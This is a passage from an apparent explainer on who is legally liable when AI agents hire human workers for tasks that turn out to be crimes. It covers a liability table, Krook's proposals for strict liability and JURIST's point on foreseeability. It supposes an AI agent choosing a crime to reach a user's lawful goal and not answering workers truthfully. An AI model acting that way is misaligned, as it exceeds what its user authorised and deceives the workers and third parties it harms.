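| The user has a lawful goal and the AI agent chooses a crime | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants the crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
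| Several users instruct the AI agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Several AI agents pass work to each other | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts 20 outcomes, five of them for the AI agent. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. These figures make the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which cannot be liable under present law. They also count each party separately, although only one party has to be guilty for somebody to answer for a crime. The first situation is the most worrying, because nobody knows what is happening if the worker doesn't.

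Civil claims for compensation don't require a guilty mind, but they often depend on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm. JURIST points out that an agent can produce an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote, never saw and could not have predicted. The first user whose agent hires someone for a crime may be able to argue that nobody could have expected it, but that defence should get weaker after several well-known cases.

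Krook thinks punishing the AI agent would not help much. If a court banned one copy, the user could start another, and banning the whole model would also affect copies that had done nothing wrong. He would instead hold people strictly liable in some cases, meaning without proof of a guilty mind. For users, this could follow the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous can be liable for the harm it does. A user who released an agent known to be dangerous would be in a similar position, though Krook accepts that this might not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before. For developers, he proposes strict liability for risks to society as a whole, comparable to the rules for companies that release dangerous chemicals.

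Krook also expects courts to require more care from workers, who might have to check a suspicious order before carrying it out. This would give them a legal reason to ask what an errand is for, which they need to know to refuse a harmful one. But someone who earns $25 for a delivery can't investigate the agent's other orders, and the agent may not answer truthfully. A duty to check would be fairer to workers if the marketplace also had to tell them who was behind an order and what it was for.
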